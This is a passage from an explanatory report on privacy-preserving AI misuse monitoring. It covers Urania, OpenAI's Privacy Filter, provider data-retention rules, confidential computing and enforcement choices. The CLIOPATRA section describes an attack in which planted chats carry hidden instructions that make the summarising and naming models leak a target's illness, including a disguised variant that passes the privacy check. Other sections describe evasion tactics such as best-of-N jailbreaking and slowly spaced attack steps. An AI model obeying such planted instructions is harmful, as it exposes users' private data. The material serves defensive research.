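Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, rebuild a simplified Clio with differential privacy. Clio's descriptions are hard to protect this way because a model writes them after reading summaries of real conversations, and no formula limits what it might repeat. Urania's final model never sees a conversation or its summary. The process has four stages:

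1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means publishes only the centres of the groups, with noise, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those below a threshold. For the rest, a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
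4. A language model writes a description from those keywords alone.

Further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee, so it holds whatever the last model writes. Adding up the ε values of the separate stages gives the guarantee for the whole process.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset from the free chatbot comparison site. They compared it with a version that had no privacy protection and measured what share of that version's topics Urania also found. The share was 72% at the loosest privacy setting, 46% and 27% at the next two, and 8% at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Between the two loosest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11% but the share of topics found fell by 36%. The researchers took this as a sign that certain kinds of conversation drop out early, though they couldn't tell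 which kinds.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When someone asked whether the model spoke Russian, the unprotected version described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its keyword list had no word for Russian. Using a list made in advance makes new misuse much harder to find, although the researchers also tried building the list from the private conversations, with noise added.

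When a language model compared descriptions from the two systems, it chose Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. This is only weak evidence that the descriptions are useful, because the same kind of judge gave both systems an average of less than 1.4 out of 5 when it scored each description separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the loss of detail more.

The privacy guarantee was also modest. Including the privacy loss from making the keyword list, ε totals about 17 at the loosest setting, which would allow one conversation to make some result up to 24 million times as likely. At the strictest setting, the total is 5 and the factor is about 150. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far smaller. In a simple test, the researchers tried to tell from the descriptions whether a set of 100 conversations included one medical conversation. The AUC (0.5 is guessing)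 was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the unprotected version, but with only 200 runs the difference could be due to chance.

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything one user sends. This matters more for an API, where a company may send a million similar requests and hiding any one of them does almost nothing to hide the company.

Google has nevertheless used the method on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images. Popular trends suit the method because they involve many people. Newer methods are also appearing. *SHIP* (2026) presents one and compares five that offer a strict guarantee.

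### CLIOPATRA: an attack on the summaries

Someone trying to learn a private fact can plant conversations for a system like Clio to process. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack on their own copy of Clio. Kairouz works at Google, where he helped develop Urania.

Each test placed an artificial medical chat, the target, among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. The attacker planted 49 chats that resembled the target, one fewer than the minimum group size of 50, so that if the target joined them, the group would be just large enough to be kept. The planted chats also contained hidden instructions. Some told the first model to pass the text on unchanged, and others told the naming model to include the illness in its description. The attacker then read the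 published descriptions.

The researchers repeated this for 100 targets, running Clio with four families of models. A language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right illness 22% of the time. The cautious attacker in the table answers only when a description contains both the known details and an illness.

| Models running Clio | Target grouped with planted chats | Right illness when always guessing | Answers from the cautious attacker | Share of those answers that were right |
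| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 65% is for Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude, the attack succeeded for 39 of 100 targets, 17 more than guessing. The attacker could tell which answers to trust, so the average understates the risk to those 17 people.

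Larger samples made the attack much harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran the system, the cautious attacker gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 other chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every answer was right, though there were only two at the largest size. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few leaks the attacker can be certain of are a serious breach, which is the usual standard in privacy research. Anthropic's studies use samples of 250,000 conversations or more.

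The researchers also tried the attack on requests for code that contained a secret API key and recovered 56 of 100 keys. That figure may overstate the danger, because each request asked for the key to appear unchanged.

### Defences and Anthropic's reply

Across the four families, the cautious attacker extracted the illness from 163 group descriptions. The model that runs Clio's own privacy check rated none of them as a privacy violation and gave the top score to more than half. Its explanations classed age, gender and common symptoms as general information, which is true of each one separately. A stronger checking model did no better.

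Removing duplicate chats or having people inspect the results would also be unreliable defenses. The researchers varied the wording of the planted chats and made the published description look like a request for a paper linking Covid-19 to some disease. With Claude models, this disguised attack worked about as often as the undisguised one.

Differential privacy helped more. Against a version of Urania with ε at 25, the cautious attacker's share of correct answers fell to between 15 and 51%, because noise sometimes put the wrong illness in a description. With ε at 50, the share was 100% for Qwen and 58 to 71% for the others. The researchers made the test hard for Urania by using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords.

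Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter access to the system. In August 2026, it published results from its pilot with outside researchers. Before publishing, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify a user from the group descriptions, and they failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

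The Imperial team worked only from the published descriptions, so it did not test planted chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but says the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward. It argues that an attacker would not know when researchers were collecting data or what they were studying, and that the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled and get past automated checks and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also point to Anthropic's reports of misusers who send millions of messages.

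Sampling supports Anthropic's side of this argument. If a study draws 1 conversation in 100, a target with one relevant conversation is left out 99 times out of 100, however many chats the attacker plants. Raising the minimum group size is a weaker defence. At the minimum Anthropic used for groups of chats in August 2025, an attacker would have needed 499 conversations from 249 accounts, and distillation campaigns have used thousands. The experiment shows that Clio's protections can fail against a determined attacker, but not that anyone has extracted a real user's secret this way.

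### Removing personal details first

Another approach is to strip identifying details from the text before analysing it. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that does this and that anyone can download. OpenAI itself uses a specially trained version. The filter labels every token in a text in a single pass and masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. It is meant to use context to mask private people's details while leaving public information alone. It can run on a customer's own computer, so the unmasked text doesn't have to leave it.

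On a large set of artificial examples, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was correct. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that many of the filter's apparent errors were mistakes in the test's labels. Correcting the labels raised the F1 score from 96% to 97%.

Scores on other data are much lower. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, found an F1 score of 0.86 on one set of artificial personal data, 0.60 on customer support and 0.46 on medical and legal text. The filter did especially badly on non-Latin scripts. OpenAI reports that a little extra training raised the score in one specialised field from 54% to 96%, so a provider could get considerably better results by labelling some of its own traffic and training the filter on it.

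Personal details with a fixed form, such as email addresses, are the easiest to detect. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Privacy Filter caught 99.4% of email addresses with false alarms on WildChat capped at 0.25%. The most sensitive details often have no fixed form. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio, a widely used older tool, caught only 7% of the most sensitive details, while two large language models caught 74% and 77%.

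A person can also be recognisable without any of the usual identifiers, for example as the finance director whose wife works for a competitor. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested Presidio combined with pattern rules on 200 artificial prompts of this sort. Most of the identifying phrases no longer appeared word for word, but at least a fragment survived in 95% of cases. A fragment could be as short as four characters, so the 95% figure overstates how many people a reader could identify. Having a local model rewrite the prompts as well barely changed the figure. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

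Masking can also remove evidence of misuse. A list of stolen card numbers and a shop's own order references could both become rows of "account number". If ten accounts ask for threatening letters to the same person, masking the name hides the strongest link between them. Agyemang and colleagues use the same placeholder each time a name appears in a request, so that the request still makes sense, but they discard the key afterward, so the name can't be matched across requests.

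### Why lone offenders stay hidden

The rules that protect an innocent person with an unusual problem also protect a lone offender, because each is a very small group. Differential privacy quantifies this protection. Suppose a provider publishes a weekly alert for some kind of misuse, with ε at 0.5 and δ at zero, and the alert appears by chance in 1% of weeks without that misuse. In a week with a single offending conversation, the privacy guarantee limits the chance of an alert to at most 1.65%. The alert can become reliable only when many conversations change the result together, as in a large campaign.

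Switching off the minimum size, as Anthropic does for enforcement, only partly solves the problem. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so one request about a dangerous chemical may be grouped with hundreds of chemistry questions under a harmless title. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Discovery and enforcement therefore need different tools. For discovery, analysts can work with descriptions of large groups without knowing who is in them. For enforcement, a provider needs a detector that checks each request or account separately, a way to trace a flag to its source, and permission for someone to read the evidence. When Anthropic finds violations in studies with Anthropic Insights, it sends the group-level results to its Safeguards team. If those results show a new kind of fraud across 300 accounts, the team can build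 a classifier that can also catch someone who tries it alone. The first person to invent a new kind of misuse would probably escape both discovery and enforcement, unless a victim or another company reported it.

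## Who keeps the data, and can misuse be detected without it?

A monitor that looks for patterns across requests has to keep some record of earlier ones. For most API customers this is not a problem, because the provider already stores their prompts and responses for a few weeks. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't agree to that. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether such customers could use the most capable models without leaving a copy of their text with the provider. By November, the two companies' arrangements were much more similar.

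### What OpenAI stores by default

OpenAI keeps two kinds of records about API requests. Abuse monitoring logs help it enforce its rules. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. The table shows how OpenAI treated some common kinds of requests in November 2026.

| Kind of request | Abuse monitoring logs | Application state | Covered by ZDR |
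| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat Completions, the basic chat request | 30 days | None, with a few exceptions | Yes |
| Responses, which can also use OpenAI's own tools | 30 days | 30 days by default | Yes |
| Batch jobs | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Transcribing speech | None | None | Yes |

Customers can apply to OpenAI for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their text out of the abuse logs but doesn't affect application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) also stops OpenAI from storing chat responses. OpenAI must approve each customer, who is then responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

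Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. If a ZDR customer submits a batch job, OpenAI may keep data until someone deletes it. Prompt caching, which saves computation when many requests begin with the same long text, can keep an encrypted intermediate form of that text for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also scans every image and file for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever arrangement the customer has, because US law requires providers to report such material.

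ZDR applies only to content. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, it does not affect the logs that record changes to a customer's users, API keys and settings. A provider can still count requests, record when they arrive and run a classifier on each one before discarding the text, but it cannot go back and read a request that seemed harmless at the time.

### Privacy law and the 2025 court order

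The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a shopper writes to the shoe shop's assistant, the shop is normally the controller and the model provider is its processor. The shop therefore needs a legal basis for using the data and must tell the shopper what happens to it.

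Misuse monitoring doesn't fit this division well, because the shop never asked anyone to search its customers' messages for weapons research. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides why and how to use personal data counts as a controller for that use, so it needs its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing harm. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a provider that stores text for 30 days should be able to explain why a shorter period would not be enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

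Published privacy policies are of limited help to API customers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept the chats indefinitely. But those policies covered consumer chat products, whereas OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer agrees. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (November 2025) compared 74 versions of policies from 11 providers and found them long, vague and written at a college reading level. The terms that matter most to an API customer are in contracts and developer documentation, which the customer's own end users might not see.

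A court can order a provider to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order covered ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users, but it did not affect ZDR customers, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that OpenAI later had to hand over 20 million users' chats in the same lawsuit.

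### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with ZDR. The rule covers what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. A ZDR customer who wanted either model had to turn on storage for the workspace where it would be used, but could keep ZDR in its other workspaces.

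By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text, according to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers can't alter the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

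Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version works. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot link the 300 attempts.

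This example justifies keeping some record of past requests, but not necessarily for 30 days. The variations may all arrive within an hour, and a monitor could recognise them from short numerical fingerprints without storing any text. Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, support a longer period because such campaigns can last for weeks and their steps share little wording.

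Even then, how long to keep data is a matter of degree, because keeping it longer slows a patient attacker without stopping the attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a monitor recognises it only if it can see five of them together. If data is kept for 30 days, an attacker who takes one step every eight days never leaves more than four steps visible, but needs five months to finish. If it is kept for seven days, one step every two days is slow enough to avoid detection, and the attack takes 38 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

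Research on detectors supports the general claim. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor caught more tasks that had been split into parts when it could read the whole session. That result doesn't show how much more misuse a provider would catch by storing text for a month instead of a day. Anthropic later cited "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, from fraud to agents carrying out destructive attacks on their own, but did not say how many of these cases it would have missed without stored text.

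Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule posed a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, because letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits.

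### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may indicate an attack.

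OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the customer stores its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff see the prompts and responses only if the customer chooses to share them, for instance to appeal.

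Text therefore still accumulates, but on the customer's side. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on the preview by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Gogia argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from earlier activity. On this view, the companies differed mainly over where the evidence should be kept. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and have the customer keep the evidence.

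OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September. The paper was out by late November, when OpenAI's data documentation referred to one of the paper's appendices and to a set-up guide. Neither the August announcement nor that documentation gives the system's recall, its false-alarm rate or the period over which it connects requests. Without those figures, a customer can judge how private the design is but not how much misuse it catches.

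The documentation also describes two exceptions that bring OpenAI's position closer to Anthropic's than it seemed in August. OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after warning that customer in writing. Under the first exception, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody may read it unless the law requires a review. Under the second, Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read text that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", a phrase that gives OpenAI considerable discretion.

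Customers in health care can use either exception for patient records if they have signed OpenAI's health-data agreement. US health privacy law therefore doesn't always prevent the provider from storing these records. For some regulated customers, the obstacle is more likely to be their own contracts and internal rules.

### Anthropic moves the logs to the customer

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The system lets customers keep the activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases and make it widely available later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

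Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. The system addresses their main complaint, about who reviewed the text. Many of these firms have staff with the training and clearance to read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their rules may forbid showing such material to outsiders.

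Monitoring remains compulsory for these models, even though Anthropic no longer needs to hold the logs. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can analyse. They check a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window.

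Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. The volume may be small. At four bytes per token, 100,000 daily requests of 2,000 tokens each produce about 24 gigabytes in 30 days. Coding agents that send 100,000 tokens with every request would produce 50 times as much. Staff could easily cost more than storage, because the customer now has to investigate the alerts.

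The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two newer designs. For Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it shows the case where a customer has chosen all three options: storage in their own account, their own keys and fully automated review.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls |
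| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What runs the analysis | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity |
| Who can read flagged text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
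| Who can act | Anthropic | The customer; the announcement gives Anthropic no stated role | OpenAI, on the label, and the customer |
| How an appeal works | No published procedure, but a reviewer can reread the text | No procedure in the announcement | The customer can send OpenAI evidence |

The two newer designs differ most in what the provider learns from an alert. OpenAI receives a label and may cut off a customer because of it. Anthropic's announcement says only that alerts go to the customer, whose staff then handle them. The head of a bankers' security group that advised Anthropic said the group's members had helped define when a person might look at the data. This suggests that human review is allowed in some cases, but the announcement doesn't list any.

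### Confidential computing

In both newer designs, an automated system has to read text that the provider's staff are not supposed to see. ZDR leaves a similar gap because it limits only what a provider keeps after answering a request. While the model runs, the text is normally unencrypted in the memory of the provider's machines, where an intruder or an engineer with enough access could copy it.

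Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in an isolated part of the hardware. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that stay inside the chip. The machine's operating system and administrators can't read the contents.
2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
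3. The customer's software sends a random number. The hardware returns a signed report containing the hash, the random number and a public encryption key that the program created inside the isolated area.
4. The customer's software traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks the random number, to rule out an old report, and compares the hash with the one it expects.
5. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the program inside the isolated area can decrypt it.

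Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation, because they let someone check from a distance which program a machine is running. The same procedure can protect a developer's model on someone else's hardware. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a system that releases the key to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, only after each side has verified the other. The weights are then readable only inside the isolated area. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover those chips too.

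OpenAI began testing this approach with a small group of customers on 25 November, under the name Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the companion to Private Safety Processing. Customers' prompts and responses stay encrypted outside the isolated hardware, so in theory OpenAI's engineers can't read them while the model is running. It is still an early test version, and OpenAI has given no date for a general release and no price, the latter according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026).

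According to the LessWrong essay, Apple, Google and Meta already use this technique to run private AI services. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on commercially available hardware. Its developers consider the results evidence that such a service is feasible. However, a leading commercial model needs far more hardware, all of which would have to pass attestation.

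### What attestation can't prove

A successful check shows that a machine is running a particular program, but the customer still has to know what that program does. If the program contains a misuse detector, publishing the code would let customers inspect it but would also help attackers evade the detector. A provider could instead show the code to independent auditors. It could also run the secret detector inside a small public program that lets out only a label, so that customers would need to inspect only the outer program.

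Labels are appealing partly because they can't carry much text. With ten categories and five levels of severity, there are 50 possible labels, and each conveys at most about 5.6 bits. At 2 bits per character, a 6,000-character memo contains about 12,000 bits. A detector designed to leak the memo through its labels would therefore need more than 2,000 alerts, and the customer would see all of them. A single alert can still reveal something sensitive, such as the fact that a law firm's staff have been asking about nerve agents.

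Software updates are a further difficulty. Every change to the model's software or the detector produces a new hash, which someone has to approve before customers' systems will accept it. Careful approval could delay the fix for a new jailbreak, while quick approval would give customers less protection from a bad update. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and the question of which parts of the system a customer must trust. According to the LessWrong essay, part of the answer to that last question is that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

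OpenAI now keeps images flagged as child abuse so that a person can review them, but nobody could do that if the images never left the isolated hardware. The system would need a way to release them, and customers would want proof that nothing else could leave the same way.

Some designs for private AI would make cross-request monitoring almost impossible. A Cloud Security Alliance article introducing a standard for confidential computing argues that a service should store no prompts or responses and keep its users anonymous. A classifier could still check each request inside the isolated hardware, but without accounts or stored text, it could not link one request to the next. Private Safety Processing avoids this problem by giving up some privacy. The customer has an account with OpenAI, and related requests remain available for analysis.

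### When the customer is the problem

How useful it is to send alerts to the customer depends on who is misusing the model.

| Source of the trouble | What an alert to the customer does |
| --- | --- |
| A thief using the customer's key | Reaches the victim, who can cancel the key |
| The customer's own agent, acting against instructions | Reaches the people who can stop it |
| An employee or end user | Helps if the customer investigates |
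| The customer itself | Warns the wrongdoer |

Anthropic's stated concerns about enterprise customers fall largely into the first two rows, where it makes sense to alert the customer. Its case reports also include examples from the last two rows. One involved the platform for life-science researchers that usually reached Claude through an API service with ZDR. If the alerts had gone only to that service or to the platform, one of them would have had to act against its own users.

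Providers can reduce this risk by choosing who gets the arrangement. Both companies restrict it to eligible customers, and a major bank is unlikely to be a front for a fraud ring. OpenAI can also act on the label itself or place a customer under Safety Retention, though it must give written notice before doing the latter. That notice would help a company whose key had been stolen, but it would also give a company that was doing something wrong a chance to stop, delete its records or move to another provider.

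Honest customers may also stop taking alerts seriously. In the earlier example of a classifier followed by a second check, 45% of the requests that passed both were real misuse. If vetted customers misuse the model only a tenth as often, that share falls to about 7.5%, and the customers' security staff would investigate about a dozen false alarms for each real case. They already have other alerts to handle. Neither company said in its announcement what happens if a customer leaves an alert unanswered.

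Splitting the alerts between customers can also hide a connection. Suppose a hacker uses keys stolen from five companies and triggers one alert at each. A provider that stores all the text could compare the five cases and find the same script, but five separate security teams would each see one odd event. OpenAI might notice five similar labels in the same week, but it couldn't tell from them whether the requests shared any wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but their announcements don't explain whether the automated analysis can compare different customers' accounts.

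### Deciding on a label alone

A provider that sees only the label "cyber misuse, high severity" can't tell whether the customer was attacking someone else's network or testing its own. To address this, OpenAI lets the customer explain and, if the customer wishes, share the relevant text. This works only if innocent customers can share that text.

Suppose OpenAI receives 100 labels, of which 50 are correct. If 40 of the 50 innocent customers send evidence that clears them, 60 cases remain, and 50 are real. If confidentiality rules let only ten of the innocent customers share evidence, 90 cases remain, and still only 50 are real. A customer's silence is then poor evidence of guilt. The banks, hospitals and law firms that wanted the arrangement are the most likely to have good reasons for their silence.

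A provider that can't read regulated customers' requests also has a harder time learning from its detectors' mistakes, and has to train them on other customers' requests. Markov and colleagues found with OpenAI's early moderation tool that labelled production requests can improve a detector far more than artificial examples do. The provider may not discover that a detector mistakes routine drug-safety reports for dangerous chemistry, because only the customer's reviewers could tell. Customers could report whether each alert was right without revealing any text. This would at least let the provider estimate its detectors' precision for each industry, though a dishonest customer could call every alert false.

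Gogia thinks the design is feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for many years, but he thinks verification is the hard part. He also says Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record that a business could use to reconstruct an incident. OpenAI doesn't claim it is, so a customer that needs such a record has to make its own.

### Theft, subpoenas and missing logs

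Stored text is valuable to thieves and to the other side in a lawsuit. An intruder who spends one day in a system with 30 days of logs can copy a month of text instead of only that day's. People with legitimate access can misuse it too. According to The Next Web, the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its storage period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

If customers keep the logs, a break-in at the provider no longer exposes every customer's stored text at once, and a court order to the provider yields less. But the logs still exist, so someone suing a bank could demand the bank's copy, including about 30 days of what its staff asked an AI model. Under ordinary ZDR, the bank might have had no such record. A large bank probably guards its data as well as an AI company does, but a small firm may not.

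Where the logs are stored also affects how well a provider can detect stolen credentials, one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for keeping data. A thief who has only an API key can't reach the customer's cloud storage, but an intruder who controls the whole cloud account might be able to read the logs, delete them or change the encryption key so that the monitor can no longer open them. The Stack reports that customers apply their own retention policies to the stored data, so a customer who wants to hide misuse might also try to shorten the retention period. A provider could detect missing or altered records by keeping a hash of each one, which would reveal almost nothing about the text. If it found any, it could suspend the account until the customer explained them.

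## What providers do with what they find

When a provider finds misuse, it has to decide what to do about the account and whether to change its safeguards to catch the next case sooner.

### From a finding to a changed safeguard

In principle, staff notice a new pattern, write or clarify a rule, label examples, update a classifier, set a threshold and measure the result. Anthropic's work on hacking illustrates some of these steps. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity and describe what Anthropic did with the results.

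They noticed that certain techniques used inside a victim's network, such as copying stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as among all the banned accounts. Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to cover such techniques. It also began developing signals for behaviour missing from the MITRE catalogue, such as a model choosing where to go next in a network without human direction. On its most capable models, it now blocks requests for things it prohibits outright, such as ransomware or mass data theft. It routes riskier work common to attackers and defenders through a verification programme.

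Guru and colleagues don't say how many examples were labelled, where Anthropic set the thresholds, or whether the updated detectors catch more attackers. Markov and colleagues documented the labelling step well for OpenAI's early moderation tool, but that tool was built to detect different harms.

Repeating the study of banned accounts wouldn't measure the improvement either. If the new classifiers work, next year's bans will include more high-risk accounts even if attackers behave as before. A fairer test would be to run the old and new detectors on the same sample of traffic and have people judge the requests where the detectors disagree.

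Providers sometimes find a potential misuse before a feature has any traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that pre-launch tests showed that the computer-use feature could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, Anthropic developed new detection methods and a way to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Sumers and colleagues later found that advertising spam was the worst genuine misuse in their data. This supports the forecast, although staff who expect spam are also more likely to notice it.

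### Choosing a response

The mildest measure is to change the model's answer without acting on the account. When a classifier suspects that someone is trying to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer Claude's reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Both measures suit uncertain evidence, because an innocent person loses only one answer if the suspicion is wrong. But a determined person can try again. Anthropic reports that the operator of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke action by the security forces. When Claude refused, the operator switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

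A warning makes sense when the customer probably doesn't know about the problem, for example because one end user is causing it. If the customer labels its end users with coded identifiers, the provider can block just that person. Otherwise, the provider has to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off everyone who uses the product. OpenAI usually waits seven days between a warning and a cut-off, which gives an honest customer time to find the person responsible but also lets a dishonest customer continue the misuse for another week.

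Closing an account is appropriate when there is strong evidence that the account holder is responsible. If someone else stole the account holder's key, closing the account would punish the victim, so the provider should cancel the key and tell its owner. The attacker can do more harm if the provider is slow to act. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacker who targeted European political parties had a tool that rotated among stolen keys so that the requests blended in with each owner's traffic, and cancelling one key would have left the others working.

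For sensitive work with legitimate uses, a provider can verify who the customer is. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber. By May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users work without certain classifiers. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had sound security practices.

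Verification could greatly improve precision. In the earlier example of 500,000 accounts, 500 security firms were flagged so often that only 1% of the accounts with three or more flags belonged to misusers. If all 500 firms were verified and the provider handled them separately, that share would rise to about 80%. If 50 of them did not join the programme, it would be only about 9%, so the benefit depends on nearly every firm signing up. Small firms and independent researchers may find it hardest to do so.

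Verified accounts are also more valuable to steal. Anthropic describes groups that try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Criminals can exploit identity checks too. One sent victims to a fake verification site that relayed a real identity check for another online service, then took over the verified session when they completed the check. A provider that removes its classifiers for verified customers therefore still needs some way to notice when a customer's behaviour changes.

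### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts. The table combines its *Platform Security* (2025) with the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*.

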